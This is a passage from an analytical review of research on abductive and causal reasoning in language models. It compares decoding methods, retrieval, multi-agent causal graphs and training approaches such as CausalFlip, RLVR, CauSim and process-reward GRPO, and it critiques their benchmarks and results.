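Kim compared published scores for the two methods with those of fine-tuned GPT-2 and concluded that improving decoding, which is how a model chooses words, could not yet replace fine-tuning. On BLEU-4, which measures word overlap, COLD scored 1.79, while fine-tuned GPT-2 scored 2.23 in 2019 and 3.06 in Kim's re-run. The conclusion fits the direct comparison between DELOREAN and the fine-tuned model, but word overlap exaggerates the gap. Fine-tuning on ART teaches a model to write like ART's crowd workers, which raises its overlap with their sentences even when it gets the cause wrong.

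Another measure in Kim's comparison, ROUGE-L, has the same weakness. It is based on the longest series of words that two sentences share in the same order. COLD scored 19.5 and Kim's fine-tuned GPT-2 scored 24.5. In their April survey, Salimi and colleagues report 19.7 for GPT-5.4. By this measure, GPT-5.4 is about the same as COLD and worse than fine-tuned GPT-2. The test sets differ, but too little to explain such an implausible ranking.

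Both methods did relatively better at revising a story after one event changes. For this task, DELOREAN's correction pulls the draft toward the old ending. When a story was changed so that Tara orders a shirt online instead of going to the mall for it, DELOREAN replaced her browsing in stores with the shop sending the shirt, and kept the line about her looking forward to wearing it. A GPT-2 trained to make small edits copied the old ending word for word 84% of the time.

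But neither method marks which parts of the ending depend on the changed event. The draft is a compromise between staying close to the old ending and following from the new beginning. On a three-point scale, COLD scored 2.12 for coherence with the new beginning, while a GPT-2 that ignored the old ending scored 2.30. COLD preserved more of the old story, 1.82 against 1.21.

### Checking suggested causes against a record

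DELOREAN and COLD can use only the information in GPT-2 and the two sentences. *Language Models Can Improve Event Prediction by Few-Shot Abductive Reasoning* (Shi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes LAMP, a system that also looks up past events. LAMP predicts the next event in a long record, such as a database of political news, in four steps.

First, a specialized model trained on sequences of events proposes candidate events, such as Tesla cooperating with Australia. A language model that has been shown ten examples by human experts then suggests four or five events that could have caused each candidate. A search program finds the past events that most resemble these suggestions, which might include a headline about rising battery prices. Finally, another network scores each candidate by how well the retrieved events support it.

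Shi and colleagues tested LAMP on events from 2022 and 2023, after GPT-3.5's training data ended. On GDELT, a database of world news events, the systems had to predict what somebody would do next and to whom. On average, the true event ranked about 40th in the specialized model's list and about 20th after LAMP reordered the list. On ICEWS, another database, the systems had to predict only the target of the action, and LAMP's reordering moved the true event from about 90th to about 20th. These averages include only cases in which the specialized model had listed the true event.

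The language model's suggestions worked better than simpler ways of finding evidence, such as taking the ten most recent events, the most recent ones with the same target, or those most similar to the candidate. The useful events were often not recent, so a system that assumed causes come just before their effects would have missed them. Retrieving more than ten events for each candidate lowered accuracy, probably because most of the extra ones were irrelevant.

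LAMP handles general and particular causes separately. The language model supplies general knowledge about what tends to lead to what, and a search checks the record for similar events. This avoids some of the problems with relying on stored knowledge, because a suggestion that matches nothing in the record retrieves only weak evidence. But an event that helps predict the outcome without causing it would raise the ranking as much as a cause would.

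The system also takes only one step back from each candidate. Shi and colleagues argue that one step is enough when the record is complete, because a complete record includes the direct causes. But Sam's story leaves out the purchase and the theft, so a search for an event that would explain the empty box would find nothing, and the system cannot build a chain through unrecorded events.

### Four experts and a judge

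In *Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts*, Koupaee, Bai and colleagues (2025) had a language model build a causal graph of a news story before answering questions about it. In one of their examples, a collider, officials ask for help after an earthquake because the city is both damaged and short of resources. Many earthquakes lead to no such request, so a model that considers one pair of events at a time may miss the link between the earthquake and the request.

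One method runs four copies of a model with different instructions. The temporal "expert" looks for events that came first. The discourse expert looks for events that involve the same people or things. The precondition expert checks whether one event would have happened without the other, and the commonsense expert looks for unstated facts that connect them. Each copy lists the causal links it finds, reads the others' lists and revises its own, for up to three rounds. Another copy then decides the final list.

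The team tested this on the news stories from CRAB, counting a pair as causal if people had rated it above 50 out of 100. They also reversed each causal pair and added it as a non-causal one. The table gives GPT-4o's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on causal and on non-causal pairs, so guessing scores 50%.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| One prompt for the whole graph | 70.9 |
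| One question for each pair | 73.9 |
| Experts without discussion | 74.9 |
| Discussion without different roles | 75.4 |
| Experts with discussion | 79.3 |

The experts' roles matter less than one would expect from their names. Removing any one expert lowered the score by 0.4 to 1.8 points. In a sample of the discussions, when the precondition expert changed its answer, the new answer was wrong two thirds of the time, although its question is the closest to the definition of a causal link. The temporal expert started out weakest and ended up strongest. The added reversed pairs favor attention to time, since an event that happened later can't be the cause.

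A full discussion also takes more than a dozen calls to the model, each producing written reasoning. None of the comparisons let a single copy of the model write as much, so some of the improvement may come from the extra text rather than the experts. The same doubt applies to the causal prompt in EMBER-Bench.

Koupaee and colleagues then used the graphs to predict events. They counted a forecast as "yes" if the model could place the event in question at the end of the graph, as an effect of what had already happened. This method got 62.7% right on ForecastQA, a set of questions about news events, a moderate improvement on GPT-4's 51.3% when asked directly. Asking GPT-4 to write a causal chain in one go did not help (50.0%). A version of BERT fine-tuned on the task scored 67.4%, and people scored 74.6%.

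For the other task, the model had to pick the next event from a list. The graph method got 55% right from a list of earlier events alone and 61% when it also had the text. Language models trained specifically on event sequences scored 46% to 50%. A single prompt scored 13% and 38%, but an answer counted as wrong if the model also accepted any other option. With the single prompt, the model may have accepted too many events, as models also did on the original CRAB questions. If so, the graph's main benefit was to make the model more selective.

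### Letting the model write instead

Asking a newer model for an explanation has replaced DELOREAN and COLD on ART. Salimi and colleagues gave each model in their survey one plain instruction and both events. Their judge accepted 94.0% of GPT-5.4's explanations, 93.0% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, an older model with no special training in long reasoning, and 74.0% of those from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Neither the survey nor *AbductionBench* includes the older methods, so the comparison is indirect, but COLD's ratings were hardly better than those of a GPT-2 that couldn't see the ending. Larger models trained to follow instructions already use the ending when it is in the prompt, and written reasoning did not make the difference here.

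In *AbductionBench*, Salimi and colleagues ran eight 2026 models with and without written reasoning, and its effects were uneven. On NeuLR, where a model has to supply the fact missing from a logical argument, written reasoning raised the average score from 39% to 62%, and seven of the eight models improved. On UNcommonsense, the stories with surprising endings, it lowered the average from 64% to 58%, and no model improved. Written reasoning may help a model combine facts stated in a text, but explaining an odd ending requires an event that the text doesn't mention. The strict marking may also penalize a model that reasons its way to a different good explanation. Some models may have reasoned privately when asked for a direct answer, which would hide part of the benefit.

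Another result casts doubt on whether models need written reasoning for short stories. Jev, a commercial decision system that picks an answer without generating text, chose the right explanation for 86.7% of ART questions, matching GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 in the April survey. On the long True Detective puzzles, it scored only 36.0%, while the best language model scored 73.3%.

On longer cases, written reasoning seems to do what BERT did for DELOREAN. Salimi and colleagues compared correct and incorrect reasoning by three models. The correct reasoning used more of the facts (72% against 61%) and compared more of the possible explanations. Whether it moved from evidence to explanation or the other way made almost no difference. These are correlations, and the correct reasoning may have made fuller comparisons simply because the puzzles were easier.

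Sampling several answers may still help. On a puzzle about a stolen book, GPT-5.6-Luna named the wrong suspect in one attempt and the right suspect in another. In the wrong attempt, it started by accusing Rusty, because the thief's note was in a chapter he cared about, and interpreted every later clue on that assumption. The correct attempt used the fact that only Uncle Ezra controlled the hiding place. A method that chose well between the two attempts would help a reasoning model in the way that ranking 20 attempts helped GPT-2.

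Of the older methods, LAMP's search has the strongest case for being kept, because reasoning alone cannot show whether a suggested cause occurred. *AbductionBench* includes five tasks in which the model has to ask for evidence, such as diagnosing a patient or finding the fault in a cloud computing system. Only 35% of the attempts opened with a relevant question or test. Those attempts ended in the right answer 39.7% of the time, against 16.6% for the rest, though the opening question may not explain the difference, since a model that understands a case will both ask better questions and answer better. Gemini-3.8-Flash's share of relevant steps fell from 52% at the start to 25% by the end. On the cloud faults, the best model found the cause 10% of the time. As in the cyberattack cases, the models had little or no hidden reasoning, so models that can reason at length before each question may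 choose better ones.

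## Fixes applied in training

A method that helps a model only while it answers can only use what the model has already learned. Kim argued in 2022 that models needed learning methods based on reasoning. GPT-2 had learned to fill gaps in stories by studying finished explanations, but Kim thought this was not enough because neural networks tend to pick up shortcuts. Several research teams have since tried reasoning-based learning methods.

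### Learning from answers alone

In answer-only training, each example is a question and its answer, and training adjusts the weights to make the answer more probable. For Sam's story, the example would be the two sentences and "The computer was delivered on the front porch." Nothing in it mentions the purchase or the thief. A model can lower its loss on many such examples by learning that the missing sentence is short, in the past tense and about something in the first sentence.

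Kim cited Luo, Peng and Ma (2020), *When causal inference meets deep learning*, for the idea of a reasoning-based method but didn't describe one. That two-page commentary addresses a different problem, learning Bayesian networks (causal graphs with probabilities attached) from measurements. Even ten variables allow more than four quintillion graphs, so a program can't try them all. The commentary describes new methods that replace this search with gradual numerical adjustment, much like the training of a neural network, and can handle more than 10,000 genes. These methods don't teach a language model to reason, and they need measurements, which Sam's story doesn't include.

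Kim was right to worry about shortcuts, though. In *AbductionRules* (2022), transformers learned to supply the fact that would explain an unexpected observation. They learned techniques that generalized, but also learned to exploit the structure of the data.

One remedy is to change the examples so that the shortcut stops working. Joshi and colleagues reversed the order of mention in a tenth of their training sentences. *CausalFlip* goes further by using examples in which the shortcut leads to the wrong answer.

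### Twin questions with opposite answers

Wang and colleagues built *CausalFlip* from sets of three events. One set is a fork in which the monsoon season causes both umbrella sales and traffic jams. The benchmark has two questions with opposite answers about each set. The questions for this set are whether an increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon (no) and whether the monsoon will increase both umbrella sales and traffic jams (yes). One question goes into the training data and the other into the test data, so a model that copies the answer to the most similar training question will be wrong.

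In half of the sets, the first event causes the second and the third is irrelevant. If every set were a fork, a model could learn that the first wording always means "no". For example, typing practice raises typing speed and the week of the city budget affects neither, so the answers to the two questions are the reverse of those for a fork. Two more parts of the benchmark apply the same design to chains and colliders.

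The team fine-tuned three copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model with 3 billion weights. The first learned from answers alone. The second learned from examples with a written step between question and answer, such as a statement that no causal path leads from the first event to the second. For the third, the training program gradually stopped scoring the written steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 1,000 test questions of each type.

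| Training | Forks | Chains | Colliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| Answers only | 52.4 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| Written steps | 89.2 | 69.0 | 85.6 |
| Steps gradually unscored | 90.0 | 75.7 | 84.9 |

Training on answers alone made almost no difference, and the model seems to have learned very little from them, whether right or wrong. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relied on similar wording, but a model that always copied its answer from the twin question would score close to zero, and this one scored above 50%.

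The written steps helped a great deal, but they also gave away information about the test questions. The step for the training question about umbrella sales describes how the three events are connected, and the test question asks about the same three events. A model could do well by remembering that description, without being able to work out how new events are connected. A model might also get both questions about each set right just by recognizing which events go together. In the published example, the monsoon obviously belongs with umbrellas and traffic, and city budget week obviously doesn't belong with typing.

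Chains were the hardest type to improve on. Some of the difficulty may come from a question that asks whether the first event directly causes the last. The correct answer is "no" because the effect passes through the middle event. But whether a cause is direct, like the number of hops, depends on how finely the events are divided.

The gradual method uses the ordinary next-token loss with a switch on each token of the steps. For a question x, steps s_1 to s_L and answer y, the loss at training step t is

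−[Σ m_k(t) log p(s_k | x, s_1, …, s_{k−1}) + log p(y | x, s)]

The switch m_k(t) is 1 if the program still scores token k and 0 if it doesn't. The program stops scoring the first tokens early in training and drops more of them later, but it always scores the answer. This is meant to teach the model to do the reasoning inside the network. Under this formula, however, the model still reads every step before it predicts the answer in training, and it may still write steps before answering in the test, so the scores don't show that the reasoning moved inside. The gradual method's only clear advantage was 6.7 points on chains. On forks and colliders, the two methods scored within a point of each other.

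Wang and colleagues then put the same irrelevant passage before the steps in every training example. Accuracy fell by an average of 16.1 points for the model trained on fully scored steps and 9.2 points for the gradual method. On chains, that first model fell to 54.7%, below the untrained model's score without the passage. The team concludes that the gradual method depends less on wording. But the gradual method stops scoring text from the front, where the irrelevant passage sits, so it soon stops training the model to reproduce that passage, while the other method continues to do so until the end of training. The test shows that the gradual method loses less accuracy when irrelevant text precedes the steps, but it provides little evidence about whether the model learns causal relationships.

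### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no worked steps, because the model writes its own. It answers each question several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable, including the reasoning in them, and the failed ones less probable. In group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, the signal for each attempt depends on how its reward compares with the group's average. If one attempt in four is right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right attempt counts as +0.75 and each of the others as −0.25. (Many versions also divide by the spread of the rewards.)

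If every attempt at a question fails, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from it. The same is true of questions the model always gets right. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts will have at least one success in a group of four only 4% of the time, and in a group of 32 only 28% of the time, so the method works poorly on questions that are far beyond the model.

The method also needs an answer that a program can check, which Sam's story lacks because several explanations fit it. Researchers have therefore trained models on causal questions with definite answers and tested whether the improvement carries over to other questions.

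### Calculating on a causal graph

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*. Each prompt described ten yes-or-no variables, the causal links between them, and the probability of each variable for every combination of its causes. This is all a model needs to calculate any answer, so the causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule out correct answers.

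The questions came from the three layers of Pearl's hierarchy: seeing, doing and imagining. Each answer was a probability and had to be within 0.01 of the true value to count as correct. A correct answer earned 80% of the reward, and proper formatting earned the rest. The team trained each copy on 8,000 questions from one layer, then tested it on 8,000 questions from each layer, using new graphs. For comparison, the team trained other copies on answers alone, and these had to give the probability immediately.

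For the two larger models, reinforcement learning beat answer-only training on seeing and doing questions, and also when the test questions were of a different type than the training questions. It did worse for the smallest model on every type of question, and for all three models when they were both trained and tested on imagining questions.

Before training, the smallest model tried to work through the probabilities but rarely succeeded. Afterwards, it often wrote down a number without any calculation. A well-formatted guess received the same small reward as a long calculation that went wrong, which may be why the model often skipped the calculation.

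Reinforcement learning moved the larger models toward calculating probabilities one variable at a time, which leaves far fewer chances for error. Suppose the ten variables form a chain and the question is how likely the last one is. Listing every combination of the first nine variables gives 512 terms, each a product of ten probabilities. Using each variable's probability to calculate the next takes nine steps with two products each.

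It also reduced mistakes such as ignoring a link in the graph or treating a change somebody made as something that merely happened, as in the popcorn example. These findings are based on 80 answers per layer, read by the language model o4-mini. The first author checked a sample of its judgments and agreed with 25 of 30 about errors and 37 of 40 about the method of calculation.

To answer a question about an imagined change, a model needs to consider two copies of the network, one for what happened and one for the change, with the same background factors in both. Lu and colleagues read a sample of the models' answers and found no attempt to do this. Adding hints about the method to the prompt hardly improved accuracy.

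Much of reinforcement learning's advantage over answer-only training probably came from writing out the reasoning. On seeing and doing questions, a 32-billion-parameter model with no extra training that could write out its reasoning did better than the same model after answer-only training. Answer-only training tended to do better on questions with few variables and reinforcement learning on those with many, as one would expect if a network runs out of layers when it has to answer at once.

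### Simulators that grow

In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) avoided overly hard questions by starting with small systems. A language model writes a short program that simulates a system of causes, then adds one variable at a time, up to ten, while software checks that the program still works. Changing a variable and rerunning the program can answer even counterfactual questions, whose correct answers can't be observed in the real world.

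Suppose Sam's computer is delivered in a parcel, and a program marks it as stolen if a thief comes by while the parcel is on the porch. A model is given the program, told that the computer was stolen, and asked what would have happened if the parcel had gone to Sam's office. To answer this counterfactual question, the model has to infer that a thief came by, change the delivery address, and follow the program again. The correct answer is that the computer would have been safe.

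Astorga and colleagues gave the variables meaningless four-letter names so that stored knowledge would not help. Qwen2.5 3B wrote solutions, a program checked them, and the team fine-tuned the model on the correct ones. This method is related to reinforcement learning but simpler, because the model only learns to imitate its own correct solutions.

The model trained on programs with two variables, then four, six and eight. At each size, the version of the model trained in the previous round wrote the new solutions. This worked better than training only on the smallest programs, only on the largest, or on solutions that the original model had written for all sizes in advance. All four methods used the same 64,800 training questions.

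The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new programs of up to ten variables, some with meaningless names and others with medical names. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right value for every variable the question asked about.

| | Meaningless names | Medical names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 14.7 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained | 39.2 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 22.5 | 28.9 |
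| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 25.8 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7 | 60.9 |

Training brought a very small model within six points of GPT-5.5 on programs like those it was trained on. It gained less on programs with medical names, where it remained behind Qwen3 4B, a newer model without this training. Every other model in the table did better with medical names than with meaningless ones, but the trained model did worse, so some of what it learned must have been specific to its training programs. Medical knowledge may have helped the other models, or the medical programs may have been easier.

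Training on programs also helped when the test described the medical systems in ordinary language. A model trained on programs did better on these descriptions than one trained on descriptions, and a model trained on programs and then on descriptions did best. Training with clearly stated links seems to help with prose, at least when the prose states every link, as it does in these descriptions but not in Sam's story.

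Astorga and colleagues also tried turning existing knowledge into programs, which could provide training data about real subjects. Qwen2.5 7B translated the rules of a stroke severity scale correctly in 52 of 100 attempts when it added one item at a time and in 20 when it wrote the whole program at once. Training on its unchecked translations would teach a model many wrong rules. Inventing a system is easier, because the program doesn't have to match a source. The 7B model improved about as much from invented programs it had written itself as from programs written by GPT-5.

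### Rewarding the reasoning as well

A checked answer gives no credit for good reasoning that ends badly and full credit for a lucky guess. A process reward scores the reasoning itself. *CEDAR-GRPO*, the method of Salimi and colleagues, combines the two in one reward:

R = (correctness + coverage + direction) / 3

Correctness is 1 if a program confirms the answer and 0 if not. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, reads the question and the reasoning and scores coverage and direction. For coverage, it lists the details in the question and marks each one that the reasoning connects to the chosen explanation. If the reasoning connects two details out of three, coverage is 0.67. Direction is 1 if the reasoning moves from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and checks it against the evidence, and 0.5 if it mixes the two.

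The three parts count equally, so a wrong answer with full marks for coverage and direction scores 0.67, while a right answer with no marks for either scores 0.33. A model that explained step by step why Sam must have failed to save could therefore score twice as high as one that correctly named the theft without explaining it.

The team trained four open models with 4 to 8 billion weights, using GRPO with four attempts per question. The 1,920 training questions came from seven datasets. In some, the model had to choose a cause or judge a piece of evidence, and in others, it had to supply a missing fact or work out a hidden rule. None of the datasets covered a specialized field such as medicine.

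The test covered 11 other tasks, including ART, logic puzzles with a missing fact, murder mysteries, medical exam questions, broken computer code and four tasks that don't involve finding explanations. Averaged over the models and tasks, the full reward raised scores by 7.4 points over the untrained models and 2.7 points over copies trained on correctness alone. It gave the highest score for every model on every task.

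The ART test had 400 questions with two explanations to choose from. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Untrained | Correctness only | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 65.3 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.3 | 74.0 | 75.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 70.3 | 73.5 | 78.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.5 | 78.8 | 80.0 |

On average, the models gained about six points, two thirds of which came from rewarding correctness alone. The process rewards added 20 correct answers out of 400 for the DeepSeek model but only two to six for the others. Differences that small could be due to chance on any one task, but the full reward is unlikely to have come out ahead in all 44 comparisons by chance. The best score, 80.0%, is about the same as the average person's in Arthur's study and lower than the larger models' scores.

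In one question that illustrates the purpose of the process rewards, Brad gazes into a fountain downtown, then walks away whistling happily, and the model must decide whether he made a wish on a shooting star or with a penny. The model trained on correctness alone chose the star, and its explanation was that Brad had seen the star's reflection in the water. The model trained on the full reward chose the penny, because people throw coins into fountains to make wishes. The first model added a detail to make its answer fit, as a generous reader does by adding a fraudulent seller to GPT-2's sentence about Sam.

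The full training raised the DeepSeek model's score on the MuSR murders from 26.4% to 57.2%, the largest gain in the study, but training on correctness alone had already raised it to 56.4%. All four untrained models scored between 20% and 27%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that something other than poor reasoning lowered their scores. They may have given many answers that the scoring program couldn't use. After the full training, they scored between 46.8% and 57.2%, roughly what guessing would achieve.

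Without the murder task, the average gain over the untrained models would be about 5.4 points instead of 7.4. The gain over correctness-only training would still be about 2.7 points, so the evidence for the process rewards doesn't depend on this task.

The subject of the training questions also mattered. When Salimi and colleagues trained two of the models on general reasoning questions, again rewarding only correctness, their average scores fell by 0.8 and 1.7 points. The same two models had gained 5.9 and 3.8 points from training on questions about explanations. Training on both questions that ask for an explanation and questions that offer a choice helped more than training on either kind alone.

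The process rewards may help for a reason unrelated to good explanations. When all four attempts at a question are right, correctness gives the model nothing to learn from, but coverage and direction still rank one attempt above another. A third version of the training, with a process reward unrelated to explanations, would show how much of the 2.7 points comes from this. The team did find that adding only coverage or only direction raised the average by about half a point or less, while adding both raised it by 2.2 points for one model and 3.5 for the other.

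### A language model as the judge

The judge can't have inflated the test scores, because programs compared the models' final answers with the correct ones. But it did determine what the models learned, and its instructions on the direction of reasoning conflict with the theory of abduction. Under those instructions, it is a "core logical flaw" to assume an explanation and check whether it predicts the observations. But that check is one of the two factors in Bhagavatula and colleagues' formula. A model that wrote "If Sam never had the money, why is there a box?" would be reasoning in the wrong direction by the judge's standard.

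The showcase answer about Brad includes such a check: wishing on a star would require him to look up at the sky, but he was looking into the fountain. In the same team's *AbductionBench*, the direction of the reasoning also had almost no effect on accuracy.

Coverage has a different weakness, which is that the judge is told to check whether the reasoning explains how a detail connects to the chosen explanation, but not whether the connection is plausible. A judge that followed these instructions literally could give full marks to the far-fetched story about the star's reflection, since it connects the fountain and Brad's good mood to the star. A strict judge might still reject it.

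Salimi and colleagues also tested whether the training improved the reasoning. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the DeepSeek model's answers on ten of the test tasks. Coverage rose from 33.1% of details to 52.9%, and the direction score rose from 0.21 to 0.60. These gains mainly show that the training worked as designed, since it rewarded coverage and direction. Training that rewarded only correctness raised coverage to 39.1% and lowered the direction score to 0.16.

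The five measures that the training did not reward are more informative. For example, the model ruled out an average of 1.29 alternatives per answer with a reason, up from 0.79, and corrected itself 1.09 times, up from 0.69. But all five are counts, so a model that simply writes more will tend to score higher. The team acknowledges that using language models both to reward and to evaluate reasoning may be circular, and that human judges would strengthen the evidence.

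### When copying written chains doesn't help

Salimi and colleagues also tried supervised training on written reasoning, which had worked well in *CausalFlip*. They generated reasoning for the same training questions and trained two of the models to reproduce it. Both models' average scores on the 11 tasks fell by 0.4 points.

Hoang and Hasan (2026), in *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning*, got a similar result with models that answer questions about pictures. They used photographs and asked, for example, what would happen to the umbrellas on a beach if a strong wind blew. In one test, the model wrote an ordinary answer. In the other, it first wrote a chain, such as "strong wind → force on umbrellas → umbrellas topple". Two language models marked everything from 0 to 10. The researchers call the difference the abstraction gap:

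gap = (average text score − average chain score) / average text score

Seven of the eight main models had a gap of about 0.5 or more, meaning their chains scored at most about half as much as their ordinary answers. CogVLM2 scored 8.1 for its answers to counterfactual questions and 1.4 for the chains.

Hoang and Hasan then trained five of the models on 45,000 examples. The 30,000 examples about changes and counterfactuals each included a chain. Training two of these models again without the chains made no significant difference. On counterfactual questions, the chains that LLaVA-NeXT wrote scored 7.28 after training with chains and 7.29 after training without them. For MiniGPT-4, the scores were 0.54 and 0.53.

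Neither model was a good choice for detecting a benefit from training. LLaVA-NeXT scored 7.61 before training, about the same as its ordinary answers, so it had little to gain. MiniGPT-4 fell from 2.05 to about 0.5 with either kind of training. The chains need only a few words and some arrows, so a model that scores lower after training on 30,000 of them probably hasn't learned the format. That suggests a problem with the model or its training more than a limit on what models can learn from chains.

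Two of the other models did improve their scores for chains about counterfactual questions, Qwen-VL-Chat from 4.28 to 6.47 and LLaVA-CoT from 1.60 to 3.70. But the researchers did not train these two without chains, so it is unclear whether the chains caused the improvement.

Some of the gap also came from the order in which the models wrote their ordinary answer and the chain. When four of the models wrote the answer first, the gap shrank for all of them, and Qwen-VL-Chat's fell from 0.50 to 0.14. A model that has already written an explanation can take the chain from its own text. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model, had no gap even when it wrote the chain first.

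These results differ from *CausalFlip*'s partly because the studies used different tests. In *CausalFlip*, Wang and colleagues scored yes-or-no answers about events whose connections were already described in the steps used for training. Hoang and Hasan scored the chains themselves, using photographs the models had not seen in training. Salimi and colleagues scored final answers, but on tasks unlike those in the training. Memorized steps could therefore help a lot on the *CausalFlip* questions but very little on the other two tests.

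The models' starting ability also seems to matter. Hoang and Hasan suggest that fine-tuning can bring out an ability a model already has but can't create a missing one. Lu and colleagues similarly found that reinforcement learning helped only the models that could already solve some of the problems.

Imitation can work when the model starts with problems it can sometimes solve. Astorga and colleagues also trained their model to reproduce written reasoning, and its score on the practice type of program more than doubled. The results may differ because their model learned from its own solutions, which a program had checked, whereas GPT-4o wrote the chains for the photographs. A model's own correct solution uses steps it can already carry out, while a stronger model's solution may skip steps the weaker one needs. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation. A direct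 test would train two copies of a model on the same questions, one on its own correct solutions and the other on a stronger model's.
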